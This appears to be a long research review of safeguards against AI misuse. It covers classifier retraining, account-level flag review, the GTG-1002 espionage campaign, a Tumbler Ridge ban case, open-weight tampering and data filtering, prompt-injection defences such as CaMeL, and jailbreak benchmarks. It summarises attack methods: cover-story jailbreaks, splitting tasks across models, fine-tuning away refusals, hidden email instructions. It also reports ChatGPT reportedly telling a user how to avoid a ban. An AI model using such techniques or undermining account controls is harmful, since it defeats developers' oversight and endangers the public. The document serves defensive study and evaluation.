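A company that records attacks can also learn from the successful ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a filter can adapt after a few jailbreaks get through. They used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, each behind an input classifier. A language model used the observed jailbreaks to write about 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the imitations and harmless prompts.

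With one observed example of each strategy, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For variants the classifier hadn't been trained on, such as the same trick with a different code, the factor was more than 15. The average success rate across both groups of attacks was 12% after retraining on the observed examples alone, and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, although the harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection as those in the test.

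The method can start only after the company notices a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check will recognize harmful answers after the user has received them. This is plausible for crude requests but much less so for disguised ones. They also fixed their variants in advance. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the retraining works might design attacks around it, and the history of other defences suggests that somebody would.

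How much rapid response helps depends on how much harm happens before the repair. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 200 times a day, and the company takes three days to notice it and one more to retrain. Over those four days, the system gives 800 harmful answers. If everyone then switches to a variant that works a fifteenth as often, about 13 get through each day. That is a big improvement if each answer does little harm, but Peng and colleagues themselves warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer can do great damage.

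Still, without rapid response, an attacker who finds a jailbreak can use it indefinitely. Rapid response means that a weapons project needing help over many months may have to search for new jailbreaks repeatedly.

### Five thousand flags a day

Human reviewers can read only a small part of what a busy service produces. Take a service with 10 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude's traffic. It produces 5,000 flags a day. If one exchange in a million is truly harmful, there are only ten harmful exchanges a day to find, so at most ten of the flags are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

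$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful})\,P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{flag})} \le \frac{0.000001}{0.0005} = 0.2\%$$

Even if a classifier misses nothing, reviewers see 499 false alarms for every real case. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours to review, which requires 52 reviewers working eight-hour days. Covering all seven days of the week, with each reviewer working five, raises that to 73. A large company can afford that many, but reviewers who clear almost every flag may well start clearing them too quickly.

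Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe in their system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Replacing that classifier with human review would be impractical, because the same service would need more than 5,700 reviewers to check those exchanges.

Grouping flags by account reduces the work further. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 people who each send 20 a day. Over a month, an honest user averages 0.3 false flags, and if these fall at random, about 0.36% of users get three or more. That is 1,800 accounts a month, or 60 a day, and four full-time reviewers could spend half an hour on each. An attacker who sent 600 requests, each with a 2% chance of a flag, would average 12 flags and stand out. But if reviewers only see accounts with three or more flags, someone who makes one or two dangerous requests never reaches them.

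### An espionage campaign

The best-documented success of this kind of monitoring is the case of GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes was Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators mainly chose targets and approved major steps.

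The operators got past the model's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

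This is good evidence that a company can detect misuse in a history of requests after missing it in the individual ones. But detection came late. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and concedes that the deception worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. A patient attacker working at a human pace would also have been harder to notice.

Anthropic's figures since then show that such bans are routine. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, a subset of its total bans. It had found them through both automated safeguards and human investigations. The analysis also led it to extend its probes to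 further signs of high-risk behaviour. These counts don't show what share of attackers the company catches, since nobody knows how many it missed.

GTG-1002's cover story worked because Claude had no way to check it. A company can check such a claim before it grants access, as OpenAI does in its separate programme for verified cyber defenders. An identity check gives the company information about the user that a prompt can't reliably supply. It also makes each new account more expensive and easier to link to an earlier one, which strengthens every safeguard that depends on counting. If each of the 3,960 accounts in the earlier illustration needed a convincing identity that cost $500, the search would cost about $2 million.

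Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish what they intend to do, however. A genuine security tester can attack a company that never hired them, and thieves can steal a verified user's login. A state-sponsored group could probably set up a real security firm with real employees. The check is most useful against people without the means to do any of this, and it gives the AI developer a name to investigate if something goes wrong.

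### A ban without a call to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager for "furtherance of violent activities". The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company considered referring the case to the police. Its threshold for a referral required credible or imminent planning. It decided it had found none and banned the account instead. In February 2026, according to police, the teenager killed her mother and stepbrother and then attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died, in addition to the attacker.

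About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shootings. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

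According to OpenAI, the technical parts of the system worked as intended. The software raised a flag, people reviewed it, and the company closed the account. The dispute is about what the reviewers should have done with the information, and measuring attack success rates would not have exposed that problem in advance.

Lowering the threshold for calling the police raises the same false-positive problem as the flags. Suppose one in 1,000 people whose violent messages reach a reviewer will go on to hurt someone. Referring all 1,000 would also send the police to 999 people who wouldn't, some of them writing fiction or in a mental health crisis. This isn't a decisive argument for OpenAI's threshold, because eight people died and staff who had read the messages reportedly disagreed about the risk. A company could also require more evidence before choosing between a ban and a referral, but a ban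 ends the conversations that would have supplied it.

A ban also has little effect if the person can come back. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which found that ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian government said the findings raised serious questions about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the investigation is right, the model's answers helped to weaken a safeguard outside the model. Account controls therefore need a model that refuses to explain how to evade them.

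### Harmful work in harmless parts

The main limit of safeguards that act on histories is that an attacker can split harmful work into parts that look harmless and spread the parts over several accounts or companies. Splitting lowers *d* in the survival formula towards the rate at which the system flags honest users, and once the two rates are equal, an attacker's account survives as long as an honest user's.

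*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can also split a harmful task between different models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without reliable refusals does the rest. In one test, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced it alone, and Llama 2 70B did so about 3% of the time at most. Together they succeeded on 43% of tasks. The gain was smaller with a different weak model, Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. Another language model judged all the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to attribute to judging errors.

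Making the strong model refuse more reliably wouldn't have prevented this, because it never received a harmful request. The system around the model has the same weakness, because the developer would have found nothing wrong in the model's logs.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting helps an attacker and how well a defender can detect it. They wrote 50 biology questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them when asked directly, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were probably guesses. Splitting had a smaller advantage on o3, where it reached 68.8% and the best ordinary jailbreak reached 56.7%.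 On o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions when asked directly, splitting did somewhat worse than the best ordinary jailbreak. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 resisted ordinary jailbreaks best and splitting helped most against it, so attackers may turn to splitting more often as checks on single messages improve.

Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. A standard guard classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split questions. Training it on examples of these same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

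They then let the defender use a user's earlier requests. Keeping only the latest ones failed, because an attacker could send harmless filler until the suspicious ones dropped out. So their safeguard kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history, and a classifier judged them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one, Llama-3-70B. A stronger model apparently gets much more out of the same history, which is encouraging because today's best models are far stronger than Llama-3-70B.

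An AUC of 0.86 is still too low for automatic bans. If the scores of honest and harmful users both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest users would catch about 45% of harmful ones. Among 500,000 users of whom 50 mean harm, it would flag about 23 attackers and 25,000 innocent people. Harmless filler raised the false alarms further. A score like this could do little more than help reviewers decide which accounts to open first.

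Brown and colleagues also assume that the company can trace every request to one user. An attacker with several unlinked accounts breaks that assumption, and one who uses several companies breaks it even if each company checks identities perfectly. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did with industry partners after GTG-1002, which helps once somebody has noticed an attack. But to find an attack whose parts look harmless to each company, they would have to pool the histories of ordinary users, which few people would accept.

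### Privacy and fairness

Every stateful safeguard requires a company to keep records of what people ask, and human review means a stranger may read them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and violent thoughts that they would not mention to anyone else. If they expect the company to report them to the police, some will stop, including people whom a conversation might have steered towards help. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of needless police involvement, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

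Companies can reduce the intrusion by storing less. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and their defence stored compact descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. A buffer like Brown and colleagues' keeps only 30 prompts from a history that might run to thousands. This improves privacy, but the 30 most suspicious-looking prompts are likely to include the ones a user would least want anyone to read. Deleting records quickly protects privacy better, but it lets an attacker who waits start again with a clean history.

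Counting flags raises a fairness objection because it repeatedly punishes some honest users. An ordinary user with a flag rate of 0.05% would average half a flag per 1,000 requests. A toxicologist's questions might be flagged 5% of the time, or 50 times per 1,000 requests, while an attacker with a 2% detection rate would get only 20 flags. Any threshold that catches the attacker would also catch the toxicologist, and a ban harms her far more than one refused answer.

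A reviewer can clear the toxicologist's account, and a verified-access programme can let her work with fewer interruptions. These measures suit someone with a university post and a work email address. An independent researcher, a student, or someone in a country where the company can't check documents may have equally good reasons and no way to prove them. A fair appeals process would help, but it would need reviewers too. OpenAI can't unblock individual identifiers, which suggests that at least one large company hasn't given appeals much priority.

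## When does only the model, or only the system design, decide the outcome?

Account controls and human review only work while the company runs the model. Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights (its parameters) can run it without them, so the only remaining protection is whatever the developer did to the model itself. Conversely, an attacker may completely fool a model that works as someone's assistant and still achieve nothing, because the software around the model blocks the harmful step.

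### A model on somebody else's computer

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can publish a guard classifier with it, but whoever downloads them decides whether to use the guard. Suppose the published program sends every prompt to the guard before it reaches the model. A user who deletes that step has an unguarded model, whether the guard would have caught 50% of attacks or 99.9%. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

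Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

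Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open one. The stolen model might be less protected than an open one, because a developer who expected to run it behind classifiers had less reason to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Preventing theft is ordinary computer security, but once the weights are stolen, only the model's own properties can limit what the thief does with it.

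Sometimes a company runs a model itself and blocks very little. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company was due to release the model's weights. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

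### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If open-weight models were many years behind closed ones, their lack of safeguards would matter much less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

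Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a newer model, is six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across all abilities since January 2026.

These averages may not predict how quickly open models will match the newest closed ones. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it has measured. It also says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, although The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2.

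Even an excellent safeguarded system may keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only some months, until somebody releases an open model with the same ability. AISI argues that this delay is still valuable because defenders can use the strongest closed models to prepare.

### How long trained refusals last

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. If the examples show a model answering harmful requests, the fine-tuned model soon stops refusing them. Researchers call such changes tampering, and a model is tamper-resistant if tampering with it takes a lot of work.

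*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each model-attack pair, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. The limit matters because careless fine-tuning can make a model comply with any request but lose the knowledge it needs to give a useful answer.

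The answers were scored from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. The worst score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of these were versions of a Llama model with added defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, the two methods that work on a model's activations. So even methods that looked like deeper forms of hardening did not make refusals durable.

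Casper and colleagues also warn about how developers test such defences. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best of these defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Defences against jailbreaks have the same problem.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it at all. They removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained.

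Their filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched all the training text for suspicious terms, which a language model had listed from about 24,000 specialist documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could check the rest and keep the harmless ones. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

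The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% there. Many of the discarded documents were harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

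The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the comparison methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers, but the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge after the same treatment.

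A plausible reason for the difference is that a filtered model is harder to attack. It has to learn the facts from the attacker's own examples, whereas a model trained to refuse already has the knowledge and a little fine-tuning can bring it out.

### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

In computing terms, 10,000 steps is very little. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that is $136. The attack also used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training:

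$$\frac{305\ \text{million}}{550\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0006$$

O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They think the main obstacle may be getting good text to train on. The documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, including its test questions. Those documents were a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and dangerous text might be harder to collect. But Casper and colleagues, a group that includes both researchers who led *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

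This argument is strongest when the attackers are amateurs. A group with its own biologists could assemble the training text, though it would also have less need for a model that knows biology.

Later work has tried to make the relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the training text and also add steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. An ordinary training step changes the parameters θ to reduce the model's error *L* on a piece of text. A suppression step moves them the opposite way on text that the developer wants the model not to learn:

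$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{suppress}}(\theta)$$

Here η and λ set the sizes of the two kinds of step. Glarou and Jaggi treated medical text as the unwanted knowledge. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore normal performance on that text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as models grew. The trend is promising, but such a model is tiny by current standards, and the method is untested on the much larger models where it matters most.

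### Where filtering fails

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstracts. Circuit breakers blocked these answers, so the two methods complemented each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

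O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right document could read it directly, so the model might add little. That is a fair point about facts, but a beginner may need help finding the right papers and understanding them. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large filtered model would find those papers. The 1,000 questions were also easy to answer from the abstract, so they don't measure how much a model helps with harder work.

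Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. For example, removing toxic text doesn't reliably produce a model that resists attempts to make it toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude takes no precise information, while a laboratory procedure depends on details found in only a few documents.

Results also vary when knowledge is filtered out of training data. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering attempt that was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that removing a whole scientific field tends to work better than removing a narrow topic. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) fits this pattern. Removing all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences made those models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but not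 other proteins.

It is much less clear how to do this kind of filtering for hacking. Finding a security flaw takes largely the same knowledge whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. One of the reports in Epoch's list found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. An open model that understands security fixes well enough to write them may always be able to do this. The best evidence for filtering therefore comes from biology, even though hacking is where we have the best measurements of how fast open models are catching up.

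### Instructions hidden in an email

In the opposite case, the model can fail completely without causing harm. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a plumber's invoice in their inbox and pay it. Another email contains hidden instructions to forward all the user's messages to a stranger. This is a prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user isn't the attacker and wants the safeguards to work.

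Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they tested that trains the model to ignore such instructions or filters them out. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a weaker attacker, who learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. The filter PIGuard had blocked every standard attack on an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate of standard attacks on that assistant close to zero, and adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take.

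### How CaMeL separates plans from data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that restricts actions more thoroughly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two language models and an ordinary program that runs the tools.

The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and nothing from the inbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the plumber, the program might find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment.

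The second model reads the emails and fills in the blanks in the plan, here the amount and the account number, but it can't use any tools. Even if the hidden text completely controls its output, it can't forward the inbox, because the plan has no step that forwards anything and the planner never receives the hidden text. The worst it can do is fill in a wrong value.

To deal with wrong values, CaMeL attaches a tag to every piece of data. The tag records where the data came from and who may read it. Before each action, the program checks the tags against a set of rules and either allows the action or blocks it. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments, which in simplified notation is

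$$\text{always}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

The assistant may send money only if both the recipient and the amount came from trusted sources. If an attacker uses an email to swap the account number, the payment fails, however convincing the email is.

The rule also blocks the real plumber's payment, because that account number came from an email too. The company could let the user confirm the payment, or allow payments only to accounts in a trusted address book. Either option makes the assistant less convenient. A looser rule that let the assistant pay the plumber by itself would also let it pay the attacker.

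### What this costs in completed tasks

The design works best when the planner can predict every step from the request. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried it on a much harder job, operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for login pages, pop-ups and failed clicks. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for an earlier benchmark of simpler office tasks.

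With this design, agents using frontier models kept at most 57% of their unrestricted performance. If an unrestricted agent completed 70 of 100 tasks, the restricted one would complete at most 40. Some small open-weight models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a prepared plan helped them more than it restricted them.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If the user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a downloaded file, the plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most can't support tasks like this. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often on such requests, where the user leaves the choice of action to the text. People might most want an assistant for these tasks, but nobody has said what the assistant is allowed to do in them.

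CaMeL's other drawbacks are smaller. The planner has to know the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, found that the agents needed this information to be reasonably useful, but describes adding it as a modest, one-time job for a developer. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran much more slowly than simple filters in its tests, because the programs CaMeL generates are longer than an ordinary response.

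Companies may accept these drawbacks because the approach doesn't require changing the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it to businesses that can't retrain the models they use, but warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do with data. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this problem with a check that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's rules apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily require, for example, that every incident ticket is eventually closed. The advance check can enforce such a requirement, and it sends plans that fail back to the planner for repair. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

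### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL firmly guarantees that only the plan determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, so text in an email can't add a new action. This holds even if the attacker completely controls what the second model writes. A defence that relies on the model recognizing an attack can't offer the same guarantee.

It doesn't guarantee that the plan receives true information. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on a web page could make an agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan and end up on a malicious site. They had left out CaMeL's rules about data, partly because such rules are hard to write for clicks. Unlike sending money, a click can do different things, such as closing a window or deleting a file, depending on what is under the pointer. They tested extra checks, such as asking a second model to confirm what was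 on the screen, and built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each. They expect any defence of this kind to reduce the risk without removing it.

The guarantee also holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. If a user copies a stranger's message into the request, the planner treats it as an instruction, and the separation no longer protects the user.

### Why dangerous knowledge is different

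A similar guarantee would be very useful for a chatbot that people might ask about weapons, but a CaMeL-style system doesn't provide one. If a user asks it how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the planner writes a one-step plan to answer the question. Every permission check passes, because the request came from the user, whom the system trusts, and the answer goes to the same user, who is allowed to read it.

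The payment assistant is still useful after the system blocks a transfer to a stranger, because its user never wanted that transfer. With the pathogen question, the harmful text is what the user wants, and providing text is the whole service. To block it, something has to read the answer and judge whether it is dangerous. The best classifiers do this well, but they still make mistakes that an attacker can search for. A permission check avoids these mistakes only because it doesn't have to interpret the text.

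The same limit applies to some prompt injections. If someone asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a planted review can make the summary recommend a terrible hotel. The system hasn't taken any forbidden action, and the user books the room themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to bring permissions back. A company could filter dangerous biology out of its model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. The system would then check who is asking without having to judge the answer. Filtering's main weakness is that a model can still use information it is given, and this design takes advantage of that. But it only works if the company keeps control of the database and the filter has removed enough. It also has the problems of identity checks.

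### Who controls the weights, and where does the harm occur?

A researcher can decide what to study by asking who controls the weights, where the harm occurs, and whether anyone can still prevent that harm after the model produces its output.

Whether system design works for an open-weight model depends mainly on whether the attacker controls the weights. A law firm that runs such a model as its email assistant has good reason to keep CaMeL switched on, so system design can protect the firm as well as it protects a closed model's customers. But someone who runs the same model to get help with a weapon will switch off every safeguard.

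| Case | Does the attacker control the weights? | Where the harm occurs | Can anyone block it after the output? | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy, asked about a pathogen | Yes | In the text | No | The model |
| Company's chatbot, asked about a pathogen | No | In the text | Yes, by judging the content | The model and the system |
| Email assistant reading planted instructions | No | In an action | Yes, by checking permissions | Mostly the system |
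| Assistant summarising a planted review | No | In what the user believes | Only by judging the content | The model and the system |

Developers and users can also split control of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe releases in which users run part of a model on their own computers and the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server. The developer could still monitor and ban users. However, every token requires communication between the two computers, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if the hidden part is small.

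Hacking can fall under different rows of the table depending on who runs the tools. If an agent attacks a website from the company's own servers, the company can block the connection, whatever the model outputs. If the model only writes the exploit and the user runs it at home, the harmful output is the code itself, and the company has to recognize it as dangerous before the user receives it. A test of the agent's permissions would therefore give no information about the second case, even if the model and the target were the same.

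## Why do most published benchmarks test the bare model?

When someone asks a company's chatbot for help with a weapon, the outcome depends on both the model and the safeguards around it. But the best-known jailbreak benchmarks mostly measure the model alone. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench, one of the most widely used, as focused primarily on a model's ability to refuse harmful requests under attack. Researchers have good reasons for testing models this way, though some of them reflect what outsiders can access more than what matters most.

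### A list of requests, an attack and a grader

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. In each test, an attack turns a request into one or more prompts, the model answers them, and a grader decides whether each answer does what the original request asked for. The result is an attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Many of these attacks search for prompts that work on the particular model being tested.

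For most requests, the grader is a language model fine-tuned for the job. It counts an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tried to comply, even if the program it wrote doesn't run. This separates the tested model's willingness to help from its skill.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. It fixes the models, settings and grader, and publishes the prompts each attack produced so that other researchers can rerun them. It also reports how many queries each attack needed.

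In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) were worried about answers that sound harmful but would help nobody. Every request in their benchmark needs specific harmful information, and their grader scores how useful the answer is. They found that earlier graders significantly overstated how well jailbreaks work, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's training also tend to make it less capable.

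### What the score leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues call filtering the most widely used defence in production, but their experiments focus on defences that change the model. JailbreakBench offers five optional defences that wrap a model, one of which cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4 from 78% to 10%. But the attacks weren't adaptive, because Chao and colleagues reused prompts that the attacks had found for the undefended model. They point out that this gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against the defence.

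Reaching that 78% also took about 1,000 queries per request on average. If a company detected even 2% of attempts and closed the account each time, the attacker would need about 20 accounts for each request. JailbreakBench has no accounts to close, so an attack that needs 1,000 attempts can score as well as one that needs two. Its query counts help distinguish the two attacks, but they leave out the queries used to prepare the reusable parts of this attack, and nobody recorded the hours of expert work.

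False refusals get more attention than they used to. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which makes its good results against most of the attacks less impressive. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, gives each model both a risk score and an over-refusal score. Its adversarial prompts don't adapt to the model under test. In one of its rankings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 shared first place with risk scores of 13 and 16 out of 100, but Claude refused 21% of the harmless prompts and o3 only 7%. Scale AI still ranks the models by risk and puts the over-refusal score in brackets.

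### Ten attacks against six filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on models with filters on both input and output. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, and ran ten attacks on seven models. The attacks ranged from automated search to conversations that gradually become harmful. The six filters were mostly specialised guard classifiers, but one was o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

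The table shows how the filters did against two of the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. TAP uses a language model to search for wordings that work, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. The false-alarm figures come from a separate test on the harmless requests.

| Filter | Harmless requests flagged | TAP attempts undetected | CodeChameleon attempts undetected |
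|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 28% | 56% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 54% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 13% | 100% |
| o3 | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the danger. PromptGuard's results can't support that conclusion, because a filter that flags every harmless request will also catch every attack. The results for o3 are much better evidence. It missed less than a tenth of attempts in every combination of attack and model, but it took about 260 times as long as LlamaGuard and cost about one cent per check. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, though these were on sensitive subjects, so the rate for ordinary traffic would be lower. One request that at least one filter wrongly flagged was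 for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over recent decades.

The undetected attempts include attacks that failed anyway, so they aren't an attack success rate. If a fraction *S* of attempts succeed without filters and a fraction *U* go undetected, the fraction that do both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ S + U - 1)\ \le\ P(\text{succeeds and undetected})\ \le\ \min(S,\ U)$$

TAP succeeded on 98% of requests without filters and got past LlamaGuard on 9%, so between 7% and 9% of attempts did both. CodeChameleon succeeded on 44% and got past OpenAI's service on 56%. The share that did both could be anywhere from zero to 44%, because the 56% that went undetected might be exactly the attempts that failed. Xin and colleagues report detection rates among successful attacks for only one of the seven models.

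They ran each attack from its official code without tuning it to the filters, so these results also give only a lower bound. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks and got past PromptGuard more than 90% of the time, although they were testing prompt injections.

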